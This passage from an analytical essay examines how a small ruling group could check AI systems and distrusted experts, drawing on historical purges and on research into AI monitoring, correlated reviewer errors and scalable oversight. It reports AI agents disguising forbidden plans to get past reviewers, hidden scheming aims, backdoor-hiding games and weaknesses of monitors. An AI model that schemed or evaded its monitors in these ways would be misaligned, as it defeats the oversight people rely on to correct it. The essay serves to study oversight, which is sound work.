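The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the Nazi government's dismissals of scientists in 1933 to measure how much experts contribute. This is usually difficult because good departments attract both good scientists and money, and it is hard to tell which makes them productive. But the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, so some departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons that had little to do with how their research was going.

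*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares this loss of scientists with the damage from bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much departments usually differ), and output was still lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect wore off. The loss of the most eminent scientists did the most harm. Research, especially in AI, now depends much more on expensive equipment, so the gap may be smaller today. Still, the finding suggests that a ruling group would find it harder to replace researchers it had driven out than data centres it had lost.

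Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, also used data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and found no sign that those who stayed became less productive after losing colleagues, even outstanding ones. So the 40 trusted people in the earlier illustration might each work as well as they did before the other 960 lost access. However, this may not hold for supervising AI. A mathematician can prove a theorem alone and write to colleagues abroad, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in depended on OpenAI's own researchers.

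The damage to the next generation was easier to find. Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) used the same expulsions to study doctoral students. Where professor quality was one standard deviation higher, students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. A ruling group that wanted to train loyal young people to check its AI would need good teachers, whom it may have just expelled.

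Nazi rule also harmed universities in other ways, such as by cutting them off from foreign colleagues. Departments that lost nobody suffered these harms too, so comparing them with departments that lost people mostly isolates the effect of the losses. But some of the departments that lost the most people may also have faced more hostility afterwards, which could explain part of their decline.

### The Venezuelan oil company

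The Venezuelan case resembles the ruling group's situation more closely, because the ruler had a real reason to distrust his experts. In December 2002, many staff at the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), joined a national strike to force out President Hugo Chávez. A strike in April of that year had already helped set off a coup that briefly removed him. Chávez refused to take the strikers back because, as the Southeast Missourian (2003) reported, he didn't trust them not to walk out again.

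The two sides disagreed about whether the staff had quit or been fired. PDVSA's president, Alí Rodríguez, said that 18,000 of the company's 33,000 employees had abandoned their posts. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Leader says former PDVSA workers still hope to win battle* (2003), a dismissed executive named Vielma said he had never abandoned his. He had been working on a plan to keep the company partly running during the strike, and Rodríguez personally fired him on 26 December when he refused to support action against the strikers. Others learned from the newspapers that they had lost their jobs. Fox News (2014) also puts the number at nearly 18,000 but calls it 45% of the payroll, which implies a larger workforce. The loss of expertise matters more than the number. Hernández and Monaldi (2016), in *Weathering Collapse*, write that PDVSA fired most of its managers and technical experts.

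For a while the company seemed able to do without them. Venezuela produced about 3.2 million barrels of oil a day before the strike. In the first week of February 2003 the International Energy Agency, which advises rich oil-importing countries, estimated output at 1.2 million, while the government claimed 2 million. By the end of July PDVSA was claiming just over 3 million, according to LatinNews' *PDVSA embarassed and embattled* (2003). In *The Venezuelan Oil Industry Collapse*, the former oil minister Rafael Ramírez cites the company's audited figure of 3.02 million for the end of 2013. He ran PDVSA for much of that time, so he has an interest in placing the collapse later. But outside figures don't show a sudden fall either. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, put Venezuelan output at 3.1 million barrels a day in 1998 and 2.8 million in 2012, a drop of about 10%.

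Hernández and Monaldi found that output from the fields PDVSA ran alone fell much faster than output from its joint ventures with other companies. By 2015 PDVSA had 150,032 employees, more than five times as many as in 2003, though about 31,000 of them worked in non-oil subsidiaries. Output per employee was 18.3 barrels a day, the lowest in 80 years of records. Drilling rigs stood idle about 40% of the time, compared with a world standard of 10% to 15%. Hernández and Monaldi blame this on a lack of experienced operators, along with equipment that didn't fit and poor logistics. PDVSA had set up a pool of new workers for its contractors, many of them from a government education programme, but some contractors complained that these recruits needed a lot more training.

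Accidents also became frequent. An engineering firm working for an insurer counted 222 in one year at the Paraguaná refineries, the country's largest, and 100 of them involved fires. A manager whom PDVSA had fired in 2003 told the Associated Press there used to be fewer than five a year, though he was not a neutral source and may have counted only serious accidents. Time (2012) reported that a gas leak in August 2012 at Amuay, one of the Paraguaná refineries, caused an explosion that killed 48 people.

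The government's investigators concluded that somebody had deliberately loosened the bolts on a gas pump at the Amuay refinery. Union leaders and outside analysts blamed poor maintenance, as the Christian Science Monitor's *What was behind Venezuela's deadly oil refinery explosion?* (2013) reported. The article also gives the company's own total for 2012 of 519 accidents and 24 deaths, which can't include everyone who died at Amuay.

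How much of this the dismissals caused is still disputed. The government blamed the strikers. Ramírez, as minister, said they had done more damage than an occupying army would have. BNamericas' *Minister* reports his estimate that the strike cost PDVSA $12.8 billion. Part of his case is plausible, since some old wells need constant injections of water, steam or gas and may not recover from an interruption. The government also took a great deal of money out of the company for social programmes and seized the firms that supplied it. After PDVSA took over a private gas-compression plant in 2009, output at El Furrial, the country's largest field, fell from about 408,000 barrels a day in 2008 to an estimated 259,000 in 2015.

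Most of the collapse came even later. *Venezuela's Hydrocarbons Sector* (Hernández 2026) shows national output falling from more than 3 million barrels a day in 2005 to about 1 million in 2025. Hernández lists the layoffs, and the replacement of experienced staff with political and military appointees, as one cause among several, and notes that the decline began before the United States imposed sanctions. *Sanctions and Oil Production* (2021) estimates that without sanctions the Orinoco Basin, which holds most of the reserves, would have produced three to five times as much as it did. If that estimate is even roughly right, the dismissals explain much less of the final collapse than of the accidents and idle rigs that came before it. Waldinger had a comparison group, but nobody can compare PDVSA with a similar company that kept its experts.

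By the company's own account, production recovered within six months. Maintenance and safety, which are harder to see, seem to have worsened for years before a refinery blew up. Oil prices rose by about 120% in real terms between 2000 and 2014, which helped to hide this. Checking AI is much more like maintenance than production. A ruling group could dismiss most of its checkers, notice no difference in how well its AI ran the country, and conclude that it hadn't needed them.

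The Amuay investigation suggests another danger. A government that has driven out its experts as traitors can blame sabotage for whatever goes wrong afterwards. If an AI system misbehaved, the ruling group might assign its few able people to look for an engineer who might have tampered with it.

### The Red Army and the Turkish air force

In June 1937 a secret Soviet court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders for treason they had not committed. The purge that followed killed three of the army's five marshals and most of its senior generals. Two and a half years later the Red Army invaded Finland and lost roughly 127,000 dead and missing, about five times the Finnish losses. In 1941 the Germans reached the outskirts of Moscow. The traditional view is that Stalin had destroyed his officer corps, removing as much as half of it according to older Western accounts.

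Historians who worked in the Soviet archives after 1991 found that the purge was smaller than previously believed. Roger Reese, a historian of the Soviet army, counts about 34,000 officers discharged in 1937 and 1938, more than 11,000 of whom were back in service by 1940. The officer corps was also about twice as large as earlier writers had thought, so the lasting loss each year was less than a tenth of the corps. Reese attributes the shortage of trained officers in 1941 mostly to the army's growth from about 1.5 million men to about 5 million in three years, which no officer corps could have kept up with.

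Other evidence suggests that the traditional view is too simple. In August 1939, with the purge barely over, Georgy Zhukov won a decisive victory over the Japanese in Mongolia. France, which had no such purge, fell to the Germans in six weeks in 1940.

But a headcount gives a marshal and a lieutenant equal weight. Tukhachevsky and his circle had developed the army's ideas about fast attacks with tanks and aircraft, and after their arrest those ideas were dangerous to defend. Fear presumably made many survivors reluctant to act without orders or report bad news. If the purge did most of its damage by frightening those who remained, a ruling group could do itself great harm by dismissing only a few people, as long as everyone else understood why.

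The war with Finland exposed some of the problem, and Stalin responded by replacing his defence minister and releasing some imprisoned officers. One of them, Konstantin Rokossovsky, became one of the best Soviet generals of the Second World War. Saddam Hussein similarly learned from his defeats by Iran.

The Turkish purge is more recent but harder to measure. During the attempted coup of July 2016, rebel officers flying F-16 fighters bombed the parliament. The government then dismissed several hundred air force pilots whom it accused of links to the preacher Fethullah Gülen, and invited former pilots to return. Estimates at the time suggested the air force had fewer than one pilot per fighter, when it needs more than one. Yet it kept flying, and in January 2018 the Turkish military said it had sent 72 aircraft on the first day of an offensive against Kurdish forces in Syria.

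Those forces had no aircraft and little air defence, so Turkey's ability to keep bombing them is little evidence of how its pilots would do against another air force. Armed drones, which Turkey had been developing since well before the coup attempt, also carried out a growing share of the strikes. A government can therefore lose much of its skill and still succeed at routine tasks for years.

### Tsarist officers and their commissars

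The Bolsheviks had seized power in Russia with a small party, and in 1918 they were fighting a civil war with hardly any members who had commanded a large unit. The people with that experience were former officers of the tsar, many of whom hated the new government. Leon Trotsky, who ran the army, conscripted them anyway and called them military specialists. By the usual count, the Red Army took in about 48,000 former officers between the summer of 1918 and the summer of 1920. At first, they made up around three quarters of its commanders.

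Trotsky gave each important commander a political commissar, usually a trusted party member, and an order was valid only if both had signed it. The commander answered for the military sense of the order. The commissar signed to certify that it wasn't a cover for treason, and was not supposed to interfere in operations beyond that. He shared the commander's headquarters, read his messages, watched whom he talked to, and could have him arrested. This arrangement suited a party that had plenty of loyal people but few who understood war, because the commissar didn't need to know whether a flanking attack was wise.

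In September 1918 Trotsky also began threatening officers through their families. He ordered the staffs to record the families of officers and announced that any officer who deserted to the enemy would be betraying his parents, wife and children. It is doubtful how thoroughly the army compiled these lists, but officers could not assume their own families had been left off.

Some of them changed sides anyway. Mikhail Muravyov, a former tsarist lieutenant colonel who commanded the eastern front, rebelled in July 1918 and died in the attempt. Nikolai Vsevolodov, who commanded the Ninth Army, went over to the Whites, the Bolsheviks' main opponents, in June 1919. The total number of defectors is uncertain, partly because officers who defected are hard to distinguish from those the Whites captured. Many in the party also distrusted the specialists. Stalin had a number of them arrested at Tsaritsyn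 in 1918, and a large minority at the party congress of March 1919 wanted to curb their powers. Lenin sided with Trotsky, most of the specialists stayed, and the Red Army won the civil war.

Supervision was only part of the reason. The specialists also got pay and rations in a starving country, and defecting was risky because the Whites often punished officers who had served the Reds. When Poland invaded in 1920, General Aleksei Brusilov, the tsar's most famous commander, appealed to former officers to defend Russia, and thousands volunteered. This fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument that a shared enemy keeps an able general loyal.

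Dual command also slowed the army, since two people had to agree before it could act. The Soviet government gradually gave up the system in the 1920s, once it had officers of its own. It brought dual command back twice when it feared its officers, first in 1937 during the purge and again in 1941 after the German invasion. It ended the first revival in 1940 and the second in October 1942.

### Physicists under Beria

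In August 1945 Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge of building an atomic bomb. Beria knew no physics and distrusted most people who did. Lev Landau, one of the best Soviet theorists, had spent a year in prison for anti-Soviet activity. Some of the other scientists on the project were Germans the Soviets had brought back after the war. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than American intelligence had expected.

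Beria feared that the intelligence he received on the American bomb might be a trick and that his own scientists might be wrong or lying. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* how Beria could use each to check the other. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had passed its design to Soviet intelligence, and only a few people on the Soviet project knew this. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, could therefore give his teams a problem after seeing the American answer and compare the results. Holloway estimates that without the stolen material, the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952.

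Most people on the project also knew only their own part of the work, and they couldn't freely leave the secret sites where they did it. For the later hydrogen bomb, separate groups, one of them under Landau, did some of the same most difficult calculations, which let the leaders check whether the answers agreed. Landau worked well, although he resented the job and gave it up after Stalin's death.

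People who knew no physics could still check a lot. Anatoly Alexandrov, who worked at the plutonium plant, later recalled that visiting officials asked how he knew the metal in front of them was plutonium and not iron. He told them to touch it, because plutonium is warm.

Beria's suspicion did harm. Soviet physicists had designed a bomb that was lighter than the American one and about twice as powerful, but they didn't test it until 1951. The first test used a copy of the American one, which everyone knew would work. Pyotr Kapitsa, a leading physicist on the committee that ran the project, complained to Stalin in 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who couldn't read the score. Stalin let him leave the project, and Kapitsa then lost his institute. Similar secrecy later helped keep the operators of the Chernobyl reactor from learning about a dangerous flaw in it. But the project succeeded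 on Beria's own terms, and it is the best historical evidence that a frightened and ignorant ruler can get excellent work from experts he doesn't trust.

### Whether the same methods would work with AI

A ruling group that distrusts both the engineers who check its AI and the AI itself could use these methods on either, but they would work better on the engineers.

Trotsky and Beria could both judge results without being experts. Trotsky could see whether his officers had taken a town, and Beria's scientists could hardly have faked a nuclear explosion in the Kazakh steppe. An engineer's report that she found no hidden goals in a model gives the ruler no such visible result to check. If she is wrong, he may learn it only when the AI acts.

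He could still test her skill by ordering one team to plant a hidden fault in a copy of the model and seeing whether the other team, not told what it was, found it. This would be much like Kurchatov comparing an answer with one he already had. The test would show whether the second team could find the kinds of fault that people think of planting, but a fault that arose by accident in training might look quite different. It would also give the first team practice in hiding things from the second.

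Good results prove even less about an AI than about a human expert. When Kurchatov's bomb exploded, it showed that he was competent and had not sabotaged the work, and from then on the Soviet state had the bomb whatever he thought of it. A misaligned AI waiting for a better moment to act against its overseers would also produce good results.

Threats worked on officers and physicists because they had families, careers and their own lives to lose. Threats would work on AI engineers too, at least for routine tests. But frightened people also hide bad news, and a checker is useful only if she reports it. Beria's physicists had to report failed experiments because a failed bomb test would have exposed them if they hadn't. An engineer who finds something odd in a model is probably safer keeping quiet. If the oddity is harmless, nobody will ask about it, and if it is serious, she may not be the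 one who gets the blame.

Nobody knows how to threaten an AI the way rulers have threatened experts. The ruler can shut a model down or retrain it, but this might only give a misaligned model another reason to hide its aims until he can no longer do either.

A commissar also understood the man he was watching. He could tell fear from boredom and notice when an officer asked too often about the road south. He could read every order his commander signed, because a headquarters issued a limited number of them, in plain language. A ruling group could copy the rule of two signatures by requiring a trusted person to countersign the AI's most dangerous decisions, such as firing weapons or training a successor. The rule would work as long as such decisions were few and the person signing could understand them. For the rest of the AI workforce, 30,000 commissars would be supervising agents that worked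 day and night, and most would soon sign without reading, as reviewers at the software company in He and colleagues' study seem to have done.

Officers also betrayed the Bolsheviks one at a time. When Vsevolodov defected, the commanders of the neighbouring armies did not, because each had his own history and reasons, and the Bolsheviks could survive losing one army. AI agents that are copies of one model would tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so if one would turn against the ruler under some condition, the others probably would too, perhaps on the same day. This similarity also helps the checkers, since finding a fault in one copy exposes it in all of them. Using models from separate companies, as Davidson suggested for audits, would restore some of the variety that existed among the tsar's officers.

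The Bolsheviks needed the specialists most for only about three years. While the commissars kept watch, new military courses trained workers and peasants as officers, and by the end of the civil war specialists were about a third of the commanders. A ruling group could likewise hire foreign experts under guard while it trained loyal young engineers. But the infantry tactics Soviet officers learned in 1919 were still useful in 1921, whereas by the time an engineer has spent three years learning to examine one generation of AI, a very different one may be running the country.

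## Whether AI can check AI in place of people

If a ruling group can't train loyal engineers as fast as its AI changes, it will have to leave most of the checking to other AI systems. AI companies already do a lot of this. In the earlier illustration, 40 trusted people were very effective with a perfect AI filter but nearly useless without one, so the group's safety could depend mostly on how well real AI reviewers work.

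### How AI review works

One AI model does the work and another reviews it. Depending on the system, the reviewer sees code, messages, a log of actions or the reasoning the first model wrote before acting. It flags whatever looks wrong, and people check only what it flags. Some reviewing models can hold up an action until a person approves it, while others go through the records afterwards.

An AI reviewer can raise false alarms or miss real problems. A small staff will mostly notice the false alarms, because they waste time every day. The staff won't notice a missed problem until it does damage, which may be years later if the AI under review is patient. A team that can't keep up with the flags will be tempted to make the reviewer less sensitive, and will have no easy way of knowing what the reviewer then misses.

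The group also has to choose which model does the reviewing. An older, weaker model is easier to trust because people have studied it for longer and it is probably worse at hiding its aims, but it may not understand what a much stronger model is doing. A separate model of about the same strength can follow the work better, but the group knows as little about its aims as about those of the model it reviews.

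As AI improves, the group will need new reviewers, and its existing AI would probably help to vet them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes such a plan. People confirm that a first generation of AI isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). That generation helps to gather evidence that the second isn't, the second does the same for the third, and so on. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, the reviewers should be able to understand what they are reviewing.

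If people misjudge the first generation of AI, later generations won't correct the mistake. A scheming first generation can sabotage the research that would have exposed its successor, and that successor can do the same for the next. Adding reviewers later doesn't help if an untrustworthy reviewer approved them. A ruling group would therefore need its best people at the beginning, just after it had driven many of them out. It might do better to start with a model from before the coup that many independent people had examined, provided it had kept a copy and knew that nobody had altered it.

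### What AI can already do for a small team

A few people with imperfect AI help can do better than either alone. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people a chat assistant that often made mistakes. On the test tasks, those people did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they did unaided.

AI has since become able to do some of the research that safety specialists do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research,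 proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes and got a score from three to five tests of the fault. It then tried again, and it could read the other copies' results.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They also worked on tests that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The retrained models almost always did better than the originals in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The methods did little harm to the models' mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

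Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year to propose fixes for seven of the ten faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted an idea without seeing its score and so couldn't improve it, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best. Picking the best of so many noisy scores also makes the AI look somewhat better than it is. Researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better too, with more time and resources. Chen and colleagues see the result as a reason to have people choose the tests, AI search for promising methods,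 and people refine what it finds. This arrangement would suit a ruling group that has only a few good people.

The study also used AI to review its own agents. One copy of Opus 4.8 read the code for each method before it ran and rejected any that used forbidden data. Another reviewer compared the code with the agent's written description of it. After each run, a monitor searched the records for cheating, and Opus 4.8 read every suspicious record in full and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the 39 was among the methods the study reported as its best.

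This is a good result for AI review, since few teams could read 1,601 such records. But the 39 are only the cases the reviewers caught, and the main reviewer was a copy of the model it was reviewing. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

A ruling group would mostly need to check and correct models stronger than the ones it trusts. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had received only part of Anthropic's training in good behaviour. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's score on a combined test of ten faults to 65%, against 72% for the finished version. But the two models were almost equally capable, so the result is weak evidence of how well this would work on a model far stronger than its reviewer.

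The agents could improve their methods only because somebody had already built tests for the ten faults. Chen and colleagues expect trouble with rare or unknown faults, since the agents can't improve their methods without a test. A ruling group has most reason to fear an AI that behaves well until it can seize power, and nobody has a reliable test for that fault.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of the remaining work involves questions on which human judgement is itself unreliable. Ten AI-written studies might each find evidence that a new model isn't scheming, which is very reassuring if the studies are independent. But if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave, they are worth little more than one study, and somebody has to notice the shared mistake.

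They also expect people to find mistakes in AI-written research harder to spot than a colleague's mistakes. Training rewards work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Some may be mistakes that humans would hardly ever make, such as giving a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model. This argument is mostly conceptual. Human research has shared blind spots too, but in most fields later experiments expose them. A ruling group that wrongly decides the AI running its army is safe may not get the chance to run such an experiment.

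### When reviewers make the same mistakes

An obvious way to catch more is to use two reviewers. Suppose each misses 10 of every 100 faults. If their errors are independent, the second catches nine of the ten faults that the first missed, so only 1% get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get through. Correlated errors, mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases, put most real pairs somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *p* of the faults and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share that both miss is

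*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this is 1% plus 9% times *r*. A correlation of 0.5 lets 5.5% of faults through.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar language models' mistakes are. How often two models agree is a misleading measure, because two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The researchers therefore counted only agreement beyond chance, and treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

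Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the written answers that 39 models gave to 8,707 questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model from Alibaba, marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger one from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%.

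Goel and colleagues can't explain why AI models' mistakes are becoming more alike. They also had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a log of an agent's actions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Two models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

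Using more reviewers helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured *r* at 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

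Some of these shared errors may be defensible, since Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about. But differences in question difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

The newest models also tend to make the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. If the errors of the two reviewers in the example, who each miss 10% of faults, had that correlation, about 6% of faults would get past both.

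Comparing reviewers doesn't reveal mistakes that they all share, because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, those mistakes cause no disagreement. Using a different kind of AI as a second reviewer may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of AI judge.

A majority vote among AI reviewers can be less accurate than the best single reviewer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right. This suggests that a ruling group should investigate every flag, even if only one reviewer raises it. It would catch more faults, but its staff would have to deal with many more false alarms.

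A ruler who asks several AI advisers whether he will still be in power in ten years has a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3, so the ruler would have learned little more from asking all three than from asking one, even though they come from different companies.

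These studies used exam questions, judgements of quality and forecasts, so AI reviewers might miss the same acts of sabotage more or less often than these figures suggest. Reviewers that share the worker's aims would be worse than those that share its blind spots, because they could notice a problem and choose not to flag it.

### Checking a more capable model

How much a reviewer catches also depends on how much less capable it is than the model it reviews. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this with games in which one model, the Houdini, tries to escape oversight and another, the Guard, tries to stop it.

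In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. In Debate, a judge listens to two models argue for opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates.

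Engels and colleagues played many models against one another as both Guard and Houdini and gave each model an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have, for each role. They compared these scores with each model's rating on a public leaderboard, which they used as a rough measure of general ability, to estimate how a Guard would do against a much more capable Houdini. If two models were 400 points apart, the stronger would win about ten times out of eleven in a game that depended only on general ability.

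At that gap, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight would succeed 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The figure for Debate is 51.7%, hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fall as the gap grows further.

These estimates already assume the best use of a chain in which each model, once checked, helps check a slightly stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step. A chain therefore works only if reviewers have an advantage over models of equal ability, for instance because finding a fault is easier than hiding one.

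Suppose this advantage is worth 400 points, and skill at the game rises in step with general ability. Checking a model 400 points stronger in one jump succeeds 50% of the time. With two jumps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With four jumps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time. If the reviewer has no advantage, a single jump succeeds 9% of the time, and two jumps both succeed 6% of the time.

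The design of the review task therefore matters as much as the number of steps. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards won more often, but more capable Houdinis hardly did. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did have an advantage, mainly because they more often wrote backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors weren't any better hidden. If this is typical, a ruling group could choose forms of review in which an AI under review gains little from being more capable, but it would need people who could identify them.

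Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are much simpler than real oversight, and that the Houdinis misbehaved only because they were instructed to. The models are also more than a year old. The calculation treats each step as independent, but a reviewer and its successor may well miss the same things.

They also point out that the risk returns with each handover to a new generation. If each handover goes well 95% of the time, the chance that 14 in a row all go well is below half. So a ruling group would benefit from slowing down, because it would make fewer handovers and could keep the jumps small.

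A reviewer that is far behind the model it checks will also raise more false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading a more accurate one scores it too low, because it marks correct answers as wrong when it would have got them wrong itself. The trusted people would then have to work out which flags came from the reviewer's own mistakes.

Reviewers may also lose some of their ability to monitor a model's reasoning, which they now rely on. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning can be monitored. However, OpenAI also found the model less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

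### One supplier and no rival reviewer

All of this applies to free countries too. Under a ruling group, though, the AI workers and AI reviewers are also likely to come from the same developer, either because the group began inside one AI company or because it merged the companies it seized.

For ordinary mistakes, having a single AI supplier may matter less than it seems. Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company had a small effect on how much models' errors overlapped. When Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models, errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. A democracy whose companies all reviewed one another's AI would also miss many of the same faults.

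Separately trained models are probably less likely to share hidden aims than mistakes. Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text and went through similar training. But a competitor's model has no obvious reason to share a planted loyalty, as Davidson argued, or a misaligned goal that arose by accident in one training run. Nobody seems to have measured how often separately trained models share a hidden aim, since no one has a good sample of models with hidden aims. If this reasoning is right, a ruling group that depends on one family of models gives up its best protection against hidden aims, which should worry it more than any other danger.

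An AI workforce loyal to a ruler would also be harder to review, because the reviewer would have to know which deceptions he had ordered. A lawful developer can tell its AI reviewers to flag deception, break-ins and attempts to take control of other systems, because its agents should hardly ever do these things. A ruling group's AI workforce may do them every day on orders. It might spy on citizens, mislead foreign governments and hide what it has done from the group's own officials. The ruler could tell the reviewer about all his secret operations, but then one more AI system would have a complete picture of the regime. Or he could train it to ignore certain kinds of deception, but then it would also miss deception of those kinds that the AI workforce carried out for its own purposes.

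A free country also has reviewers who want to find something wrong. A competitor gains customers by showing a rival's model is unsafe, and a journalist gains a story. They may exaggerate, but they look for faults the company's own staff would rather not find. Inside a ruling group, everyone who works on the AI reviewer reports to people who want to hear that the AI it checks is loyal.

### Keeping several independent models

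A ruler who understood this could have several AI systems from different sources check one another. Dictators often keep several security services for the same reason, so the idea would be familiar. The measurements of correlated errors also suggest which combinations of systems would help.

Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak models added more independent evidence than mixing strong models from different companies. The errors of a leading model and a small model that anyone can download had a correlation of only 0.07. Six leading models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8.

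Suppose a strong reviewer misses 8% of faults and a weak one misses 34%, roughly the error rates in that study. If their errors have a correlation of 0.07, about 3.6% of faults get past both. If the strong reviewer is instead paired with another that misses 8%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8% get past both. The weak model is therefore the more useful second reviewer, even though it misses about four times as many faults.

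This helps a ruling group, because it can run small open models on its own computers without outsiders learning what they read. A foreign developer might have planted something in them, but it is unlikely to be an instruction to protect the ruler's misaligned AI.

The drawback is false alarms. If a weak reviewer wrongly flagged one hour in ten in the earlier illustration, the 40 trusted people would have 72,000 flagged hours to read each day and time for only 240. A stronger model could sort the flags, but the group would then depend on that model's judgement again. Independent evidence also doesn't always produce a better verdict. When Hossain and colleagues let the judges vote on the same 400 cases, the three strongest models did slightly better by themselves than the mixed panel of 11, though the mixed panel did better on another set of questions.

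Older models from the ruling group's own company would put secrets at almost as little risk and might understand the work better. But they probably have more in common with the current model, since the company is likely to have built one from the other or trained both on similar data.

A second strong model from a separate company would give better protection but have the greatest drawbacks. To be useful, it has to read the first model's records, which include the regime's most sensitive operations. If the second company's engineers can see what their model flags, they learn those secrets too. The ruler could run a copy of the model where its makers can't see the results, but then they couldn't correct its failures, and he would need trusted people of his own who understood it.

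The ruler would also have to give up some control. If the second AI can only report what it finds, the first can keep acting until somebody responds. If the second AI can halt the first, whoever controls it can switch off the ruler's police and army. A ruler who has just used AI to seize power would see this danger at once. He could require two people from different factions to approve a shutdown, which would protect him against one ambitious engineer but delay a shutdown in an emergency.

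The two systems would also have to stay independent, but ordinary pressures would make them more alike. The ruler has too few good engineers to staff two companies properly, so he would be tempted to have the same people run both. They might train both models on the same data, or use one to write training examples for the other because this is quick and cheap. Each decision would make sense by itself, but together they would gradually make the second reviewer a copy of the first.

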